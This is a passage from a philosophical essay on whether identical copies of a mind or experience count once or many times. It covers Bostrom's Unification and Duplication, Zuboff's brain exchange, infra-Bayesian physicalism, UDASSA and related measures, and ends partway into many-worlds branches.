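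His third argument is about evidence. Scientists measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 K. In an infinite universe, some observers will get a reading of 3.1 K by mistake or hallucination, even if the true temperature is 2.7 K. Under Duplication, these observers are rare. If one reading in a million is 3.1 K when the true temperature is 2.7 K, and one in a million is 2.7 K when the true temperature is 3.1 K, then a reading of 2.7 K favours a true temperature of 2.7 K by 999,999 to 1. Under Unification, each exact experience of seeing either reading occurs once, whatever the temperature is, so neither reading is more common when it is correct and the observation is not evidence for either temperature.

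Even if there were more possible ways of experiencing a reading of 2.7 K, that wouldn't help us tell which temperature was right, because there would be just as many if the true temperature were 3.1 K.

Unification also makes experience depend on very remote events. A person's brain might begin to produce a new experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34, when it enters one that already exists in some distant galaxy. A defender of Unification would presumably say that the experience is still there at 10:34 but has another basis. That makes the view less bizarre, but pricking one's finger still may not add any pain to the world. Bostrom concedes that there might be other ways to defend Unification against these results, though he expects such defences to be less natural.

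### Exchanging two brains a quarter at a time

Bostrom found only one explicit discussion of the issue in the literature, and it supports Unification. In *One Self*, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff imagines a mad scientist who has put someone's brain at one end of an operating table and an exact duplicate at the other. The scientist feeds both brains the same signals, so each has the experience of sitting and reading. He then swaps a quarter of one brain for the matching quarter of the other, too quickly to disturb what either is doing.

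It seems wrong to say that the reader has moved to the other end of the table because a quarter of her brain has, or that she is now a quarter somebody else. So she is still where she was. The scientist then swaps the second, third and fourth quarters, and at each step there is just as little reason to say that she has moved. But after the last step, all the matter from the left is on the right and vice versa, just as if the scientist had picked up the two brains and exchanged them, and then everyone would say that the reader had moved.

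The two procedures differ only in their history, and Zuboff finds it implausible that this difference could determine which end of the table she is at. He concludes that a single subject had a single experience, which occurred in both brains from the start.

Zuboff compares an experience to a novel. A bookshop with two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* has two books but only one novel, with one hero. Cutting both copies down the spine and swapping their first halves changes which book is which, but doesn't change the novel. If one copy is burned, the novel is still in the shop. Zuboff drew from this a hope of immortality much like Dai's intuition. On this view, if a meteorite kills someone in the middle of a sentence, and the experience of reading on occurs anywhere else in the universe, at any time, she reads on.

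Bostrom answers that the brain exchange doesn't count against Duplication, because at every stage there are two working brains, each with its own stream of experience. There are two streams whether we say that the brains changed places or that they stayed where they were and exchanged all their matter.

This seems right as far as counting goes. If two ashtrays exchange their parts a quarter at a time, it also becomes hard to say which is which, but nobody concludes that there was only one ashtray. Zuboff anticipates the comparison and replies that one can describe a brain as half here and half there, but never a subject or her experience. His argument therefore depends on there always being a definite answer to where the reader is. Someone who accepts Duplication can deny this, because one can know that there are two streams without having a rule for tracking each over time.

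Zuboff later added a statistical argument. On the usual view, a person could exist only if particular matter came together in a particular pattern, which was enormously unlikely. If only the pattern matters, her existence was much more likely, so it is strong evidence for the pattern view. He compares this to a thousand coins all landing heads, which is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely if they are all double-headed as if they are all fair. The comparison depends on treating "I exist" like the result of a coin toss that could have gone otherwise. SIA treats existence similarly, so anyone who rejects SIA will probably be suspicious of this argument too.

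A different argument for counting copies once is that the number of physical copies of an experience isn't well defined and so can't matter morally. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* calls this the "Ignore-Copies" view. Some machines may well be neither clearly one copy nor clearly two, but the number is still clear when a hundred computers stand in a hundred different galaxies. Similarly, borderline cases of mountains don't stop anyone from counting the clear ones.

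### Counting experiences and valuing them

A commenter on Dai's post asked whether the preference for A comes from a partial belief in Unification or from an ethical view that two identical streams of experience aren't twice as valuable as one. These explanations are easy to confuse because both imply that a hundred copies are worth less than a hundred times as much as one.

| View | Experiences in place of one | Value of 100 copies | Value of gamble B |
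|---|---|---|---|
| Unification | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Duplication, with later copies worth less | 100 | Between 1 and 100 | Between 0.01 and 1 |
| Duplication, with value adding up | 100 | 100 | 1 |

A person's choices between gambles won't always reveal which view she holds. If she has 90% credence in Unification, which counts a hundred copies as one, and 10% in Duplication, which counts each copy, then a hundred copies have an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9. Someone who is certain of Duplication but discounts additional copies might also value a hundred at 10.9, and would then accept the same gambles.

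The two people can still disagree about what they should believe. Suppose a fair coin determines whether one simulation runs or a hundred. Under SIA, someone who accepts Duplication has a credence of 100/101 that a hundred are running, however little she values the extra copies. If she accepts Unification instead, there is arguably only one observer to count after either result, so her credence is 1/2. For the same reason, Bostrom's argument about the background radiation does not apply to someone who merely discounts the value of copies. She can agree that correct readings are far more common than false ones and treat readings as evidence in the usual way.

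She still has to answer his ethical arguments. If the universe already contains infinitely many copies of every brain state, and the value of extra copies shrinks towards zero, then the next copy is worth nothing. One commenter suggests that the intuition behind A covers only copies that are relatively near each other, so perhaps only nearby copies should reduce each other's value. But it's hard to see why distance should matter when the copies don't interact at any distance.

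The usual reason for discounting is that people value variety. In one commenter's example, there are nine identical Bobs and one Alice, all equally happy, and eight of the ten have to die. It seems clearly better to save Alice and a Bob than two Bobs, although the total happiness is the same. Another commenter compares the last spotted owl with the ten-billionth human and thinks the owl might be worth more, though others strongly disagreed. Variety is a property of the whole group, so valuing it doesn't require any single Bob's life to be worth less to him.

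Variety is a poor reason to discount pain, however, because nobody wants suffering to be more varied. Discounting repeated pleasures while adding up repeated pains has odd results for lives that contain both. Suppose a life contains 10 units of pleasure and 9 of pain, and the value of identical pleasures grows with the square root of their number. One such life is worth 10 − 9 = 1. Two identical ones are worth 14.1 − 18 = −3.9, so adding the second copy would be bad even though the life is good for the person living it.

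Any kind of discounting also has to handle copies that are almost identical. Suppose each of the hundred simulations differs from the rest by one speck of dust that somebody notices. If only exact copies share their value, there are suddenly a hundred full simulations to count, and A and B tie again. A commenter considers three ways to deal with this:

- Any difference at all makes two copies separate people. This gives specks of dust enormous importance.
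- A second copy counts in proportion to the information needed to describe it, given a description of the first. This makes eccentrics more valuable than ordinary people, who resemble each other more.
- A second copy's value rises with that information up to a limit, after which it counts as a full person.

With the limit set at 1, the third rule gives a second copy at distance D from the first a value of min(D, 1). The value changes continuously with D, and nearly all real people count equally. Another commenter called the limit arbitrary, though it at least fits how people treat one another, since nobody gives two friends fewer rights because they think alike.

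Another argument against letting copies add up is practical. Imagine an AI that can pay 10 units of money to see a film worth 100 units of enjoyment. The cinema offers to copy it ten thousand times for 1,000 units, show every copy the same film and then merge them back into one. Adding up the copies' enjoyment gives a net gain of 1,000,000 − 1,000 = 999,000. The commenter who proposed this example thinks a sane AI would refuse, and suggests averaging over the copies instead, which gives 100 − 1,000 = −900. The argument is persuasive for an agent that wants a good life for itself and will end up with one memory of one film. It is less persuasive for a utilitarian, who might think the cinema was offering a great deal of enjoyment at a low price.

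### A loss function with no place for a count

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is the most developed formal theory that counts identical copies once. Kosoy and Appel designed it for agents that treat themselves as part of the physical world (*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, 2021), and Vanessa Kosoy later discussed it in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022). Its central idea is that value belongs to the computations a universe runs, not to the physical objects that run them.

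The theory begins with every conceivable assignment y of outputs to the programs under consideration. Most of these assignments get some outputs wrong. A set α contains the assignments that the physical facts don't rule out. If every assignment in α gives a program the same output, the universe is running that program. Ogren (2025) illustrates this with 7 × 9 in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. If every assignment in α gives 63, something physical depends on the answer, such as a calculator or 63 objects in a grid. If some give 16 and others 42, nothing in the universe depends on it.

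This requires a special kind of uncertainty, because an ordinary probability distribution that was certain of every program's output would imply that the universe was running all of them. Infra-Bayesian agents instead use a set of distributions, without regarding any as more likely than another, and choose whatever does best in the worst case. An operation called the bridge transform is used to infer which programs are running from an agent's joint beliefs about physics and programs.

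The agent then minimises the expected value of a loss function, L(y, α). A hundred synchronised simulations leave open exactly the same assignments as one, so α and the loss are the same. The number of copies does not appear in the formula and could matter only indirectly, for example if a larger program used several of the copies as parts. An agent that cares about the simulated world therefore prefers A in Dai's case, because A guarantees that the simulation keeps running, while B gives it only a 1% chance.

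Kosoy and Appel's theory has a more surprising feature that they call the monotonicity principle. Running more computations can never increase the loss. Kosoy illustrates it with a selfish agent that cares about only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green one:

L(neither) ≥ L(red only) ≥ L(both)

L(neither) ≥ L(green only) ≥ L(both)

The principle holds because the bridge transform can establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't. A closer look at the physical world might always reveal some small detail that depends on the program. An agent that hated a certain computation would have to plan for the worst case, in which the universe was already running it, so avoiding it would bring no improvement.

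For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst possible outcome, and extra copies never do any harm. Kosoy and Appel suggest a particular loss function for such an agent:

L = min over h of (max over d of ℓ(d))

Here h ranges over the histories that the agent's copies experience, d over the complete lives that begin with h, and ℓ(d) is the loss from a complete life. The maximum means that a copy whose life is cut short is assigned the loss of the worst life it could have gone on to have. The minimum means that only the copy with the lowest loss matters. If three copies live full lives with losses of 2, 5 and 9, the agent's loss is 2. Adding a tortured copy with a loss of 20 leaves it at 2. If the copy with the loss of 2 had never existed, the agent's loss would be 5.

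Kosoy says that a sum over programs could replace the minimum, as long as it obeyed the monotonicity principle. Copies that run different programs would then add up, but exact duplicates still wouldn't, because they run the same program.

Kosoy and Appel call this "an odd state of affairs", since people can easily imagine worlds worse than nothing. They suggest that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that something may be wrong with the theory, or that an agent can never be sure that death is the end. They also consider accepting the principle. About a year later, Kosoy still regarded the conflict with human preferences as the strongest objection to the theory.

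Ogren removes the principle with a "conservative" bridge transform. It starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs no more computations than the agent's beliefs require, so the agent can believe that a program isn't running and can prefer it that way. The change affects what follows for creating and deleting minds, but not for exact duplicates:

| Change to the world | With the monotonicity principle | Without it |
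|---|---|---|
| Add an exact duplicate of a running mind | No difference | No difference |
| Add a new mind that is in pain | Never worse | Can be worse |
| Delete one of two exact duplicates | No difference | No difference |
| Delete the only copy of a mind in pain | Never better | Can be better |

Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change. In their version, without the change, an agent that learns more detail about the physical world only ever narrows down which computations are running. The change breaks this rule, and they expected this to make learning harder for the agent.

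Both versions imply that copying a brain in pain is harmless if the original continues anyway, which Bostrom took as a reason to reject Unification. His infinite universe is a harder test, because every computation the agent cares about would then be running no matter what the agent did. Kosoy and Appel point out that such a hypothesis has little influence on what the agent chooses, since no choice changes the loss much if it is true. The agent therefore acts mainly on hypotheses in which its choices matter. This avoids paralysis, but it is strange for someone with good astronomical evidence that the universe is infinite, because she would be helping people on the basis of theories she thinks are probably false.

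## A computer split down the middle

The hundred synchronised simulations run in different parts of the universe, so there are clearly a hundred of them. It's harder to count two computers that used to be one. After arguing that duplicate brains have separate experiences, Bostrom asks when the second experience begins. He assumes that a computer running the right program would have experiences, and imagines one that simulates a person and her surroundings. Two such computers will stay in step, like the hundred simulations.

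He builds the computer out of copper wire and divides each wire lengthwise in four steps:

1. Current flows along the wire as the program runs.
2. Someone imagines a plane running along the middle of the wire. No current happens to cross it.
3. Someone inserts a thin sheet of insulation where the plane was.
4. Someone cuts through the insulation and moves the two halves far apart.

Doing the same to every memory register and logic gate produces two complete computers. The strength of the current plays no part in the computation, but Bostrom also has the power supply adjusted so that each computer gets as much current as the original did.

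According to Duplication, there is one stream of experience at the start and two at the end. Imagining a plane through the computer can't affect it, and the last step only moves apart two machines that already work separately. So Bostrom concludes that the second stream begins when the insulation goes in.

The insulation changes what would happen if something disturbed one half. If something blocked the upper half of an uninsulated wire, the current would flow around the obstacle through the lower half, so the two halves can't compute different things. Once insulated, each half would process its own input if the inputs differed. Bostrom thinks such counterfactual links help determine how many minds there are. He adds that Colin Klein's account of computation, which refers to the dispositions of a machine's parts, gives the same answer. The upper half of a wire has no separate disposition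 to conduct or block a signal until there is insulation beneath it.

No current was crossing the plane before someone inserted the plastic sheet, so the same currents flow afterward. If the simulated person is in pain, inserting the sheet therefore doubles the amount of pain without changing any current. Someone who finds this incredible could say that the second experience begins when the halves move apart, but then whether two independent machines contain one experience or two would depend on the distance between them. They could also take the result as a reason to doubt Duplication.

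### Two ways to insulate gradually

Bostrom then looks more closely at the insulation step, and finds that there are two ways to do it gradually.

One way to split the computer is to insulate a few components at a time. At first, each signal divides before a logic gate, passes through two identical gates and rejoins. The computer has twice as many gates but can't run any more programs than before. A single gate's work is far too simple to produce an experience, so there is still only one stream. The engineer then lengthens the doubled stretches until they cover much of the circuit. Once a doubled stretch is large enough, and stays separate for long enough, to produce an experience by itself, that fragment of the person's experience exists twice. For example, there might be two experiences of seeing a room while the rest of the person's mind exists only once. Bostrom doesn't find this especially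 puzzling, because each fragment either has a complete duplicate or has none.

The other way is to insulate every component at once with a sheet that is too thin to work properly, and then thicken it. Bostrom models a leaky sheet as a set of devices between the halves, each of which lets a signal through with probability p, so the insulation ranges from none when p is 1 to perfect when p is 0. If each device is fixed as open or closed before the program starts, some parts of the circuit are insulated and others aren't, and the rule about fragments applies as before.

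If the devices keep resetting themselves, the halves will normally exchange signals all the time and support only one stream. But by luck, every device could block every signal for the whole run, and the halves would then run separately. With p at 1/2 and only a thousand settings, the chance of this is about 1 in 10³⁰¹, though it would happen eventually given enough runs.

Bostrom considers the view that a system must be reliable to some degree to implement a computation, and that a lucky sequence only imitates one. Since reliability comes in degrees, it seems that duplication must too, and one might have to say that there are 1.78 experiences. The 0.78 would be the degree to which the whole experience is duplicated, rather than the portion of it that is duplicated.

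### Eighty-five hundredths of an experience

That number sounds absurd, but Bostrom argues that it isn't a problem for Duplication in particular, because a single computer with unreliable parts raises the same difficulty. He describes three ways in which such a computer could get through a program without a mistake:

- Each part has a reliable core that a chance device sometimes overrides, but the device never acts during this run. The computer implements the program.
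- The chance device overrides some of the cores, but its random outputs happen to be right. The computer only imitates the program.
- The parts have no reliable core. Each gate is simply disposed to give the right output with a probability of, say, 99%, and every gate happens to do so.

In the last case, a run of a thousand operations would go right about once in 23,000 attempts. To interpret such a run, Bostrom imagines a series of computers with less and less reliable gates, ending with one whose outputs are unrelated to its inputs. The first computer implements the program, but the last doesn't. The unreliability affects every part of the experience equally, so no part can disappear before the others. It also seems implausible that making the gates very slightly less reliable could remove the whole experience at once.

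Bostrom concludes that the amount of experience falls smoothly along the series, and that a computer somewhere in the middle might produce 0.85 of an experience. The person's pain would feel exactly as it would on perfect hardware, but there would be less of it. He considers calling this amount "intensity", but thinks the word could mislead people, because an intense pain feels different from a mild one.

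Bostrom rejects the objection that an experience either happens or doesn't. The physical system underneath changes gradually, he argues, so it would be arbitrary for the experience not to. If Duplication is true, an experience can exist once, twice or many times, so its existence already isn't all or nothing.

An expected-value calculation would treat these fractions like any other quantity. Ten computers with 0.85 of a pain each would contain 8.5 pains. If each run also had a 50% chance of success, the expected total would be 4.25. Unreliability would then reduce the total twice, because a run may fail and because a successful run contains less experience. Counting both reductions is legitimate if Bostrom is right that successful runs contain less experience, but it is a good reason to look closely at his argument.

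Bostrom's distinction between kinds of unreliable parts is hard to maintain. Suppose a chance device overrides a gate's core 2% of the time and then picks an output at random. The gate is right 99% of the time, like a gate with no core. In a thousand operations without a mistake, the device will typically have acted about ten times and picked the correct output each time. By Bostrom's rule, that computer only imitated the program, while a computer with coreless gates and exactly the same pattern of successes might contain most of an experience. Under the rule, a single lucky output also spoils an implementation, which is the kind of sharp boundary he rejects elsewhere. He could perhaps say that a lucky output spoils only a fragment.

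Bostrom doesn't offer a formula that turns 99% reliability into 0.85 or any other number. He also describes an alternative view, on which it is indeterminate whether an unreliable computer implements the program. People might still choose to use fractional numbers to replace an ordinary concept that is too imprecise for these cases. Someone deciding whether to run such a computer would then choose a number by convention rather than try to discover one, even though the welfare of a mind is at stake.

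### One bet for a thick computer

The forum post *Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena* considers joining two computers rather than splitting one. In its example, a computer is printed on a flat sheet. Gluing it face to face with its mirror image makes one computer that is twice as thick, and peeling them apart makes two thin computers again. If two thin computers have twice as much experience as one, it's natural to think that the thick one does too.

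The post argues against this with a version of Sleeping Beauty. A coin flip determines whether a person runs on one thin computer (heads) or two (tails), and each computer can bet. As with Beauty's tickets, the best policy is to bet as if the probability of tails were 2/3. Now suppose that tails leads to one double-thick computer instead. If thickness counted the same way as number, the right betting probability would still be 2/3. It would rise to 10/11 for a computer ten times as thick and 1,000/1,001 for one a thousand times as thick.

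But the experimenter offers the thick computer only one bet. If a ticket costs x and pays 1 unit after tails, buying it has an expected profit of

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x

so the right betting probability is 1/2. A person who paid 0.60 because her computer might be thick would lose 0.10 on average.

The post adds an argument about selfishness. It imagines testing whether a double-thick computer is two people by asking it how many Chinese dinners to order. The computer runs the same program as a thin one, so it would ask for the same number of dinners and weigh its own interests against other people's in the same way. A programmer could make it measure its own thickness and care more about itself when it was thicker. But she could also make it care more about itself at high tide, and nobody would conclude that high tides create experience. In both cases, she would only be adding a term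 to the computer's utility function.

### What the odds record

Betting odds of 1/2 might show only how the experimenter offers the bets, not how many experiences there are. One can test this by changing the bets while leaving the computers, and therefore the number of experiences, the same. If the experimenter settles the thick computer's bet twice, once for each layer, its break-even price rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If two thin computers share an account and he honours only one of their tickets, their break-even price falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

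The nine deciders, who shared one donation, also did best by acting as if heads and tails were equally likely, although nobody doubts that they have nine separate minds. The argument from odds therefore shows how a thick computer should bet but not how much experience it has. The post's author also warned that betting behaviour isn't always a good guide to probability, and gave the absent-minded driver as an example.

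The argument about dinner has a similar weakness. If two thin computers each order one dinner through a single shared telephone line, the restaurant receives one order, because the number of orders depends on how many output lines the box has.

The post also makes a stronger claim, that "experience" in this sense just comes from the ways a computer can interact with the world. If that's true, the betting odds leave nothing out. But this is hard to accept when the simulated person makes no bets, places no orders, and is simply in pain for an hour. A technician who could glue two such computers together would want to know whether that would halve the suffering. She could say the answer depends on what she cares about, much as Armstrong does for Beauty's wakings. That is a reasonable view about value, but betting odds don't give her a reason to hold it.

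### The length of an address

Some people think that gluing computers together or peeling them apart shouldn't change how much experience there is. They can get this result by giving each implementation a measure instead of counting implementations. The best-known proposal is UDASSA ("universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption"). Finney (2005) described it as his current view in a mailing-list post, *UD + ASSA*.

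The universal distribution assigns every string of bits a weight, which is the probability that a general-purpose computer outputs that string when given a program of random bits. Each extra bit in a program halves the chance of producing it at random, so if the shortest program for a string is K bits long, the string's weight is roughly 2⁻ᴷ. Under the absolute self-selection assumption, a person should regard her present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments, with those of greater weight more likely to be drawn.

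In *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney suspects that most of an observer's weight comes from programs with two parts. One part generates a universe and the other finds the observer in it. If the parts take n and m bits, the program contributes a weight of 2^−(n+m). Everyone in the same universe shares the first part, so differences in their weights come from m, in effect the length of an address.

Finney says that exact copies count, because a second copy has its own address and so adds weight. The same reasoning can apply to thickness. If an address of m bits finds one layer of a double-thick computer, another address of about the same length finds the other layer, and both lead to the same experience. The total weight is

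2 × 2^−(n+m) = 2^−(n+m−1)

which is twice the weight of a thin computer. After someone peels the layers apart, there are still two addresses, so the total doesn't change. There is then no need to say when the second experience begins.

UDASSA also helps with infinite universes. Most locations in an infinite universe have very long addresses, so infinitely many copies can have a finite total weight. But weighting people by address length means that identical people can have very different weights. Suppose a million copies of a person are in numbered rooms, and the address of each includes her room number in binary. The number 1,000,000 takes 19 more bits to write than 1, so the copy in the last room has about 1/500,000 of the weight of the copy in the first. It's hard to believe that her pain matters that much less.

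Weighting people by the thickness of their computers also leads to odd choices. Suppose a simulated person on a two-atom-thick computer can either let someone remove one layer or agree to be shut down if a coin lands tails. Both options halve her expected weight, so she should be indifferent between them, even though she would never notice losing a layer and the coin toss might kill her. Large, slow computers are also easier to locate than small, fast ones, so moving to better hardware could be like taking a serious risk of death.

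These results depend on what kind of address is shortest. If an address is a set of coordinates, a thick computer has more addresses. But an address could instead be a short program that finds a computer at one time and then follows it as it changes. Removing a layer would hardly affect the length of that program. Splitting the computer in two would require one more bit to specify which half to follow, so each half would have half the original weight.

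| Change to a two-layer computer | Total weight with coordinates | Total weight with tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 2 | 1 |
| Remove a layer | 1 | 1 |
| Peel it into two computers | 1 + 1 | ½ + ½ |

Which kind of address is shorter depends on the general-purpose computer that runs the programs, and there are infinitely many such computers. Finney notes that the weights given by any two of them agree to within a constant factor as programs get longer. That isn't much help here, because the dispute over the thick computer is about a factor of two.

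### Why Dai gave up the weights

Wei Dai, who came up with UDASSA, later rejected it. He gave his reasons in messages he wrote in 2007 and reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. He imagines that a mad scientist has uploaded someone into a computer simulation and throws a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, the scientist makes 90 more copies of the prisoner. The prisoner then has to guess whether it landed on 0, and the scientist will support her family if she guesses right. All the copies are deterministic and give the same answer.

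If the copies have equal weight, the prisoner should have a credence of 91/100 that the die landed on 0. But her family gets the money in only one case out of ten if she says yes, and in nine out of ten if she says no. Dai would say no. The number of copies doesn't matter to him, because it doesn't affect whether the family gets the money.

A commenter replies that 0.91 could still be the right credence, as long as the prisoner remembers that her family gets paid once per universe, not once per copy. If she divides the credit, as the nine deciders could, she gets 0.91/91 = 0.01 for yes and 0.09/1 = 0.09 for no, which restores the nine-to-one odds. So the case shows that someone who wants to help her family shouldn't multiply the payment by the weight of her own experience, but it doesn't show that UDASSA gives the wrong credences.

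Another commenter doubts that UDASSA gives 0.91. Specifying one of the extra copies takes about 6.5 more bits (log₂ 90), so the copies might share the weight of one person instead of each adding a full weight. The credence would then stay at about 0.1. This is the same disagreement as the one about tracking.

Dai concluded that what matters is the measure of the outcomes a person can affect, and that this measure can simply represent how much she cares about them. He also thinks the measure no longer has to be objective, because nobody is drawing a moment of experience at random. On this view, a person who doesn't care about thickness can leave it out of the measure.

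### Three brains and one body

*We need a theory of anthropic measure binding* (mako yass, 2021) presents a more general problem. Someone knows that she is one of two brains but not which one, and she has to prepare for a different fate depending on which she is. One is an older, heavier model. The other consists of three redundant brains that run in step and control one body. The heavier brain has twice the mass of the other three together. The problem is to determine how likely she is to be the heavier one.

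If each physical brain counts equally, the probability that she is the heavier brain is 1/4. If brains count in proportion to their mass, it is 2/3. If neither number nor mass matters, it is 1/2. Suppose she can take one of two precautions, one worth 3 units if she is the heavier brain and the other worth 2 units if she isn't. The first is better whenever the probability is above 2/5, so she should take it unless each brain counts equally. A theory of "measure binding" would settle which probability is right by specifying how much experience each physical system has.

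The post tentatively favours mass or energy as the basis for the weights, and suggests that the same weights should determine how much people care about a mind. Building a heaven for minds with almost no weight would then be a catastrophic waste. The post rejects the view that only the pattern of a computation matters, for a reason similar to Bostrom's argument about the background radiation. If bizarre experiences counted as much as ordinary ones, people should expect their lives to be much stranger than they are.

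Weighing minds by mass includes the large part of a computer that does no computing, so one commenter suggests using the energy that goes into computation instead. Another points out that under either rule, an efficient computer would have less of the same experience than a wasteful one. This second commenter suggests measuring how much information a system processes, but later leans towards Kosoy's view that counting copies doesn't make sense in general.

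### Voting computers

Engineers already build systems with triple redundancy. A commenter on mako yass's post describes aerospace control systems in which several computers receive the same frame of data, which contains the latest sensor readings and the last agreed output. Each computer calculates a new output from that frame alone. The majority output controls the vehicle and becomes part of the next frame, so a computer that makes a momentary mistake can rejoin the others immediately.

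Suppose three such computers run a program that would produce experiences on a single computer. In Bostrom's terms, they are independent during a frame, because each would process its own input if the inputs differed, and the vote at the end of the frame joins them again. They therefore resemble his circuit with doubled stretches, and the number of experiences should depend on how long a frame lasts. If they vote every microsecond, there is probably only one experience, because separate ones don't have time to form. There are three for nearly all of each hour if they vote hourly.

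When the frames are short, redundancy might still increase the amount of experience a little. If each of three computers gives the right output 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 99.97% of the time. A mind that had only a fraction of an experience on one unreliable computer would have closer to a whole one on three.

The other accounts give these results:

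| Account | Weight of three computers in step, where one computer has a weight of 1 |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's independent parts | About 1 with short frames, 3 with long ones |
| *Double-thick transistors* | 1, because the system makes one bet |
| UDASSA with coordinates | About 3 |
| UDASSA with an address for the whole system | About 1, divided among the computers |
| Mass or energy | 3, if the computers are alike |
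| Pattern only | 1 |

These differences matter to someone who has three computers and wants to create as much happiness as possible. She can run three different people on one computer each, or one person redundantly on all three. If the redundant system counts as one person, running three different people is three times as good. If it counts as three, the options are about equal, and the extra reliability may make redundancy better.

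### Rocks that compute

Each of these accounts needs a way to tell which physical systems run the program. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, on a simple view of computation, every ordinary object runs every basic program that takes no input. For example, a program might alternate between two states, A, B, A, B. A rock changes slightly from moment to moment, so it passes through four physical states, r1, r2, r3 and r4, in the same time. If "A" means "r1 or r3" and "B" means "r2 or r4", the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. A longer list of definitions would match the rock to any other program of this kind.

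If this is enough for implementation, counting implementations is hopeless, because every rock runs any agent's decision procedure and any mind in pain, whatever anyone does. MacAskill raises a milder version of this worry when he objects to FDT that the US economy might be running an agent's algorithm.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a system implementing a program must go through the right states in the actual run, and must be such that it would also have done so if it had started differently. The definitions for the rock don't cover that second requirement. But Chalmers found that adding this requirement alone is still too weak, because a simple device with a clock and a dial can satisfy it for any program without inputs.

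He therefore also required the system to have the right internal structure. A computer's state consists of the states of many separate parts, such as its memory cells, and each part of the program's state has to correspond to a different part of the physical system. These parts must then affect one another as the program specifies. A program with 100 two-valued cells has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and the system has to be one that would respond correctly to any of them. A rock is very unlikely to meet this condition for a program as complicated as a mind.

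A condition of this kind also fits Bostrom's claim that the insulation makes the difference. Before the insulation is added, nobody can set the upper half of a memory register to 1 and the lower half to 0 and expect each to keep its value, so the halves can't count as separate parts. But Chalmers's answer doesn't remove the borderline cases. If the dispositions have to hold without exception, real computers implement nothing, because their parts sometimes fail. If exceptions are allowed, someone has to say how many, which is the problem that led Bostrom to the figure of 0.85.

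UDASSA has a different answer to Putnam. A program that finds a mind in a rock must already contain nearly everything about the mind, because the rock supplies none of that information. A program that finds one in a brain can be much shorter. The visible universe has room for roughly 4 × 10⁸³ brain-sized regions, so specifying the location of one takes about 280 bits, plus whatever is needed to interpret what is there. The program for the rock might need billions of bits to describe the mind. The rock therefore gets some weight, but too little to affect any decision.

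A commenter on mako yass's post thinks there may be no correct answer about which systems run an algorithm. An algorithm has to work for any input, but a pocket calculator only ever receives some of the possible inputs. The commenter holds that the other inputs exist only in the mind of someone who is uncertain about the world, so a count of implementations can't be a basic fact about the universe. Chalmers and Bostrom would presumably answer that a calculator is disposed to add 2 and 3 whether or not anyone wonders about it, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

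### When there is no whole number

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) give the most recent defence of uncountable minds in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*. They define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that someone has together, such as the warmth of tea, the taste of a cake and a memory. They claim that experiences needn't always form such neat bundles.

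Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine a system that changes in tiny steps from having no brain to having one. Either it is conscious throughout, it is never conscious, it becomes conscious at an exact moment, or there is a period when it is neither clearly conscious nor clearly not. They set aside the first two options, which only radical views of consciousness allow. They find a sudden jump implausible because each step changes the system so little. A similar argument, from Luke Roelofs, starts with two brains and joins them one neural connection at a time until there is a single mind.

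This is close to Bostrom's argument about unreliable gates, but Schwitzgebel and Nelson distinguish two possible conclusions. The number of subjects could be intermediate, such as exactly 0.36, or it could be indeterminate, so that neither "zero" nor "one" is definitely right. According to one popular theory, information is conscious when a "global workspace" broadcasts it throughout the brain. If a workspace of size 1,000 gave zero subjects and one of size 2,000 gave one, a workspace of size 1,500 might give half a subject, or some other fraction, since the number need not rise linearly. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think people are right to wonder what could make one fraction correct rather than another, and they claim only that the number isn't always a definite whole number.

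Schwitzgebel and Nelson illustrate cases between one subject and two by imagining a pair of alien brains that share some tissue. If each brain has a million experiences of its own and they share only the faint sound of a distant motor, there are two subjects. If they share a million experiences and differ only over a green dot and a red dot, it seems better to say there is one slightly divided subject. As the first case gradually turns into the second, there is a stage at which neither answer is right. They think that counting two overlapping bundles of experience throughout gives the wrong result when the overlap is nearly complete.

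A natural objection is that nobody can imagine being half a subject, or having two experiences that are neither fully unified nor fully separate. The reply is that asking someone to imagine this is contradictory, because anyone who tries will imagine one definite, unified experience, which such a mind wouldn't have.

The argument depends on the basis of consciousness varying gradually. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a mathematical measure of how integrated a system is, always gives a whole number of subjects. Schwitzgebel objects that, on this theory, tiny differences in structure can therefore cause large jumps in the number. Someone who accepts the theory could reply that consciousness does have such jumps.

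If Schwitzgebel and Nelson are right, three voting computers with frames of medium length might be neither definitely one subject nor definitely three. This need not affect a choice between running one person on all three computers and running a different person on each. Someone can prefer the three different people because the redundant system has at most three subjects on any reading. But if the alternative is two people on two computers, the redundant system is worse if it counts as one subject and better if it counts as three.

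Taking the average and calling it two would treat the problem as ordinary uncertainty, when there may be no fact to be uncertain about. Schwitzgebel and Nelson give a similar warning about an AI system in orbit that is linked to 200 robots and is indeterminate between being one subject and being 201. Calling it 101 subjects would make it sound too much like 101 ordinary people.

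## Branches of a quantum measurement

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett published in 1957, everyone constantly splits into copies, and the physics attaches weights to them. Before a measurement, quantum mechanics describes a particle as a combination of states such as "spin up" and "spin down", each with a number called an amplitude. In textbook accounts, the measurement has one random outcome, whose probability is its squared amplitude (the Born rule). Everett removed the randomness by applying the ordinary equation of motion to everything, including the apparatus and the experimenter, so that both outcomes occur. The world divides into branches, and in each branch a successor of the experimenter remembers a different result. Each branch still has a weight, its squared amplitude, but this can't be the chance that the branch exists, because all the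 branches exist.

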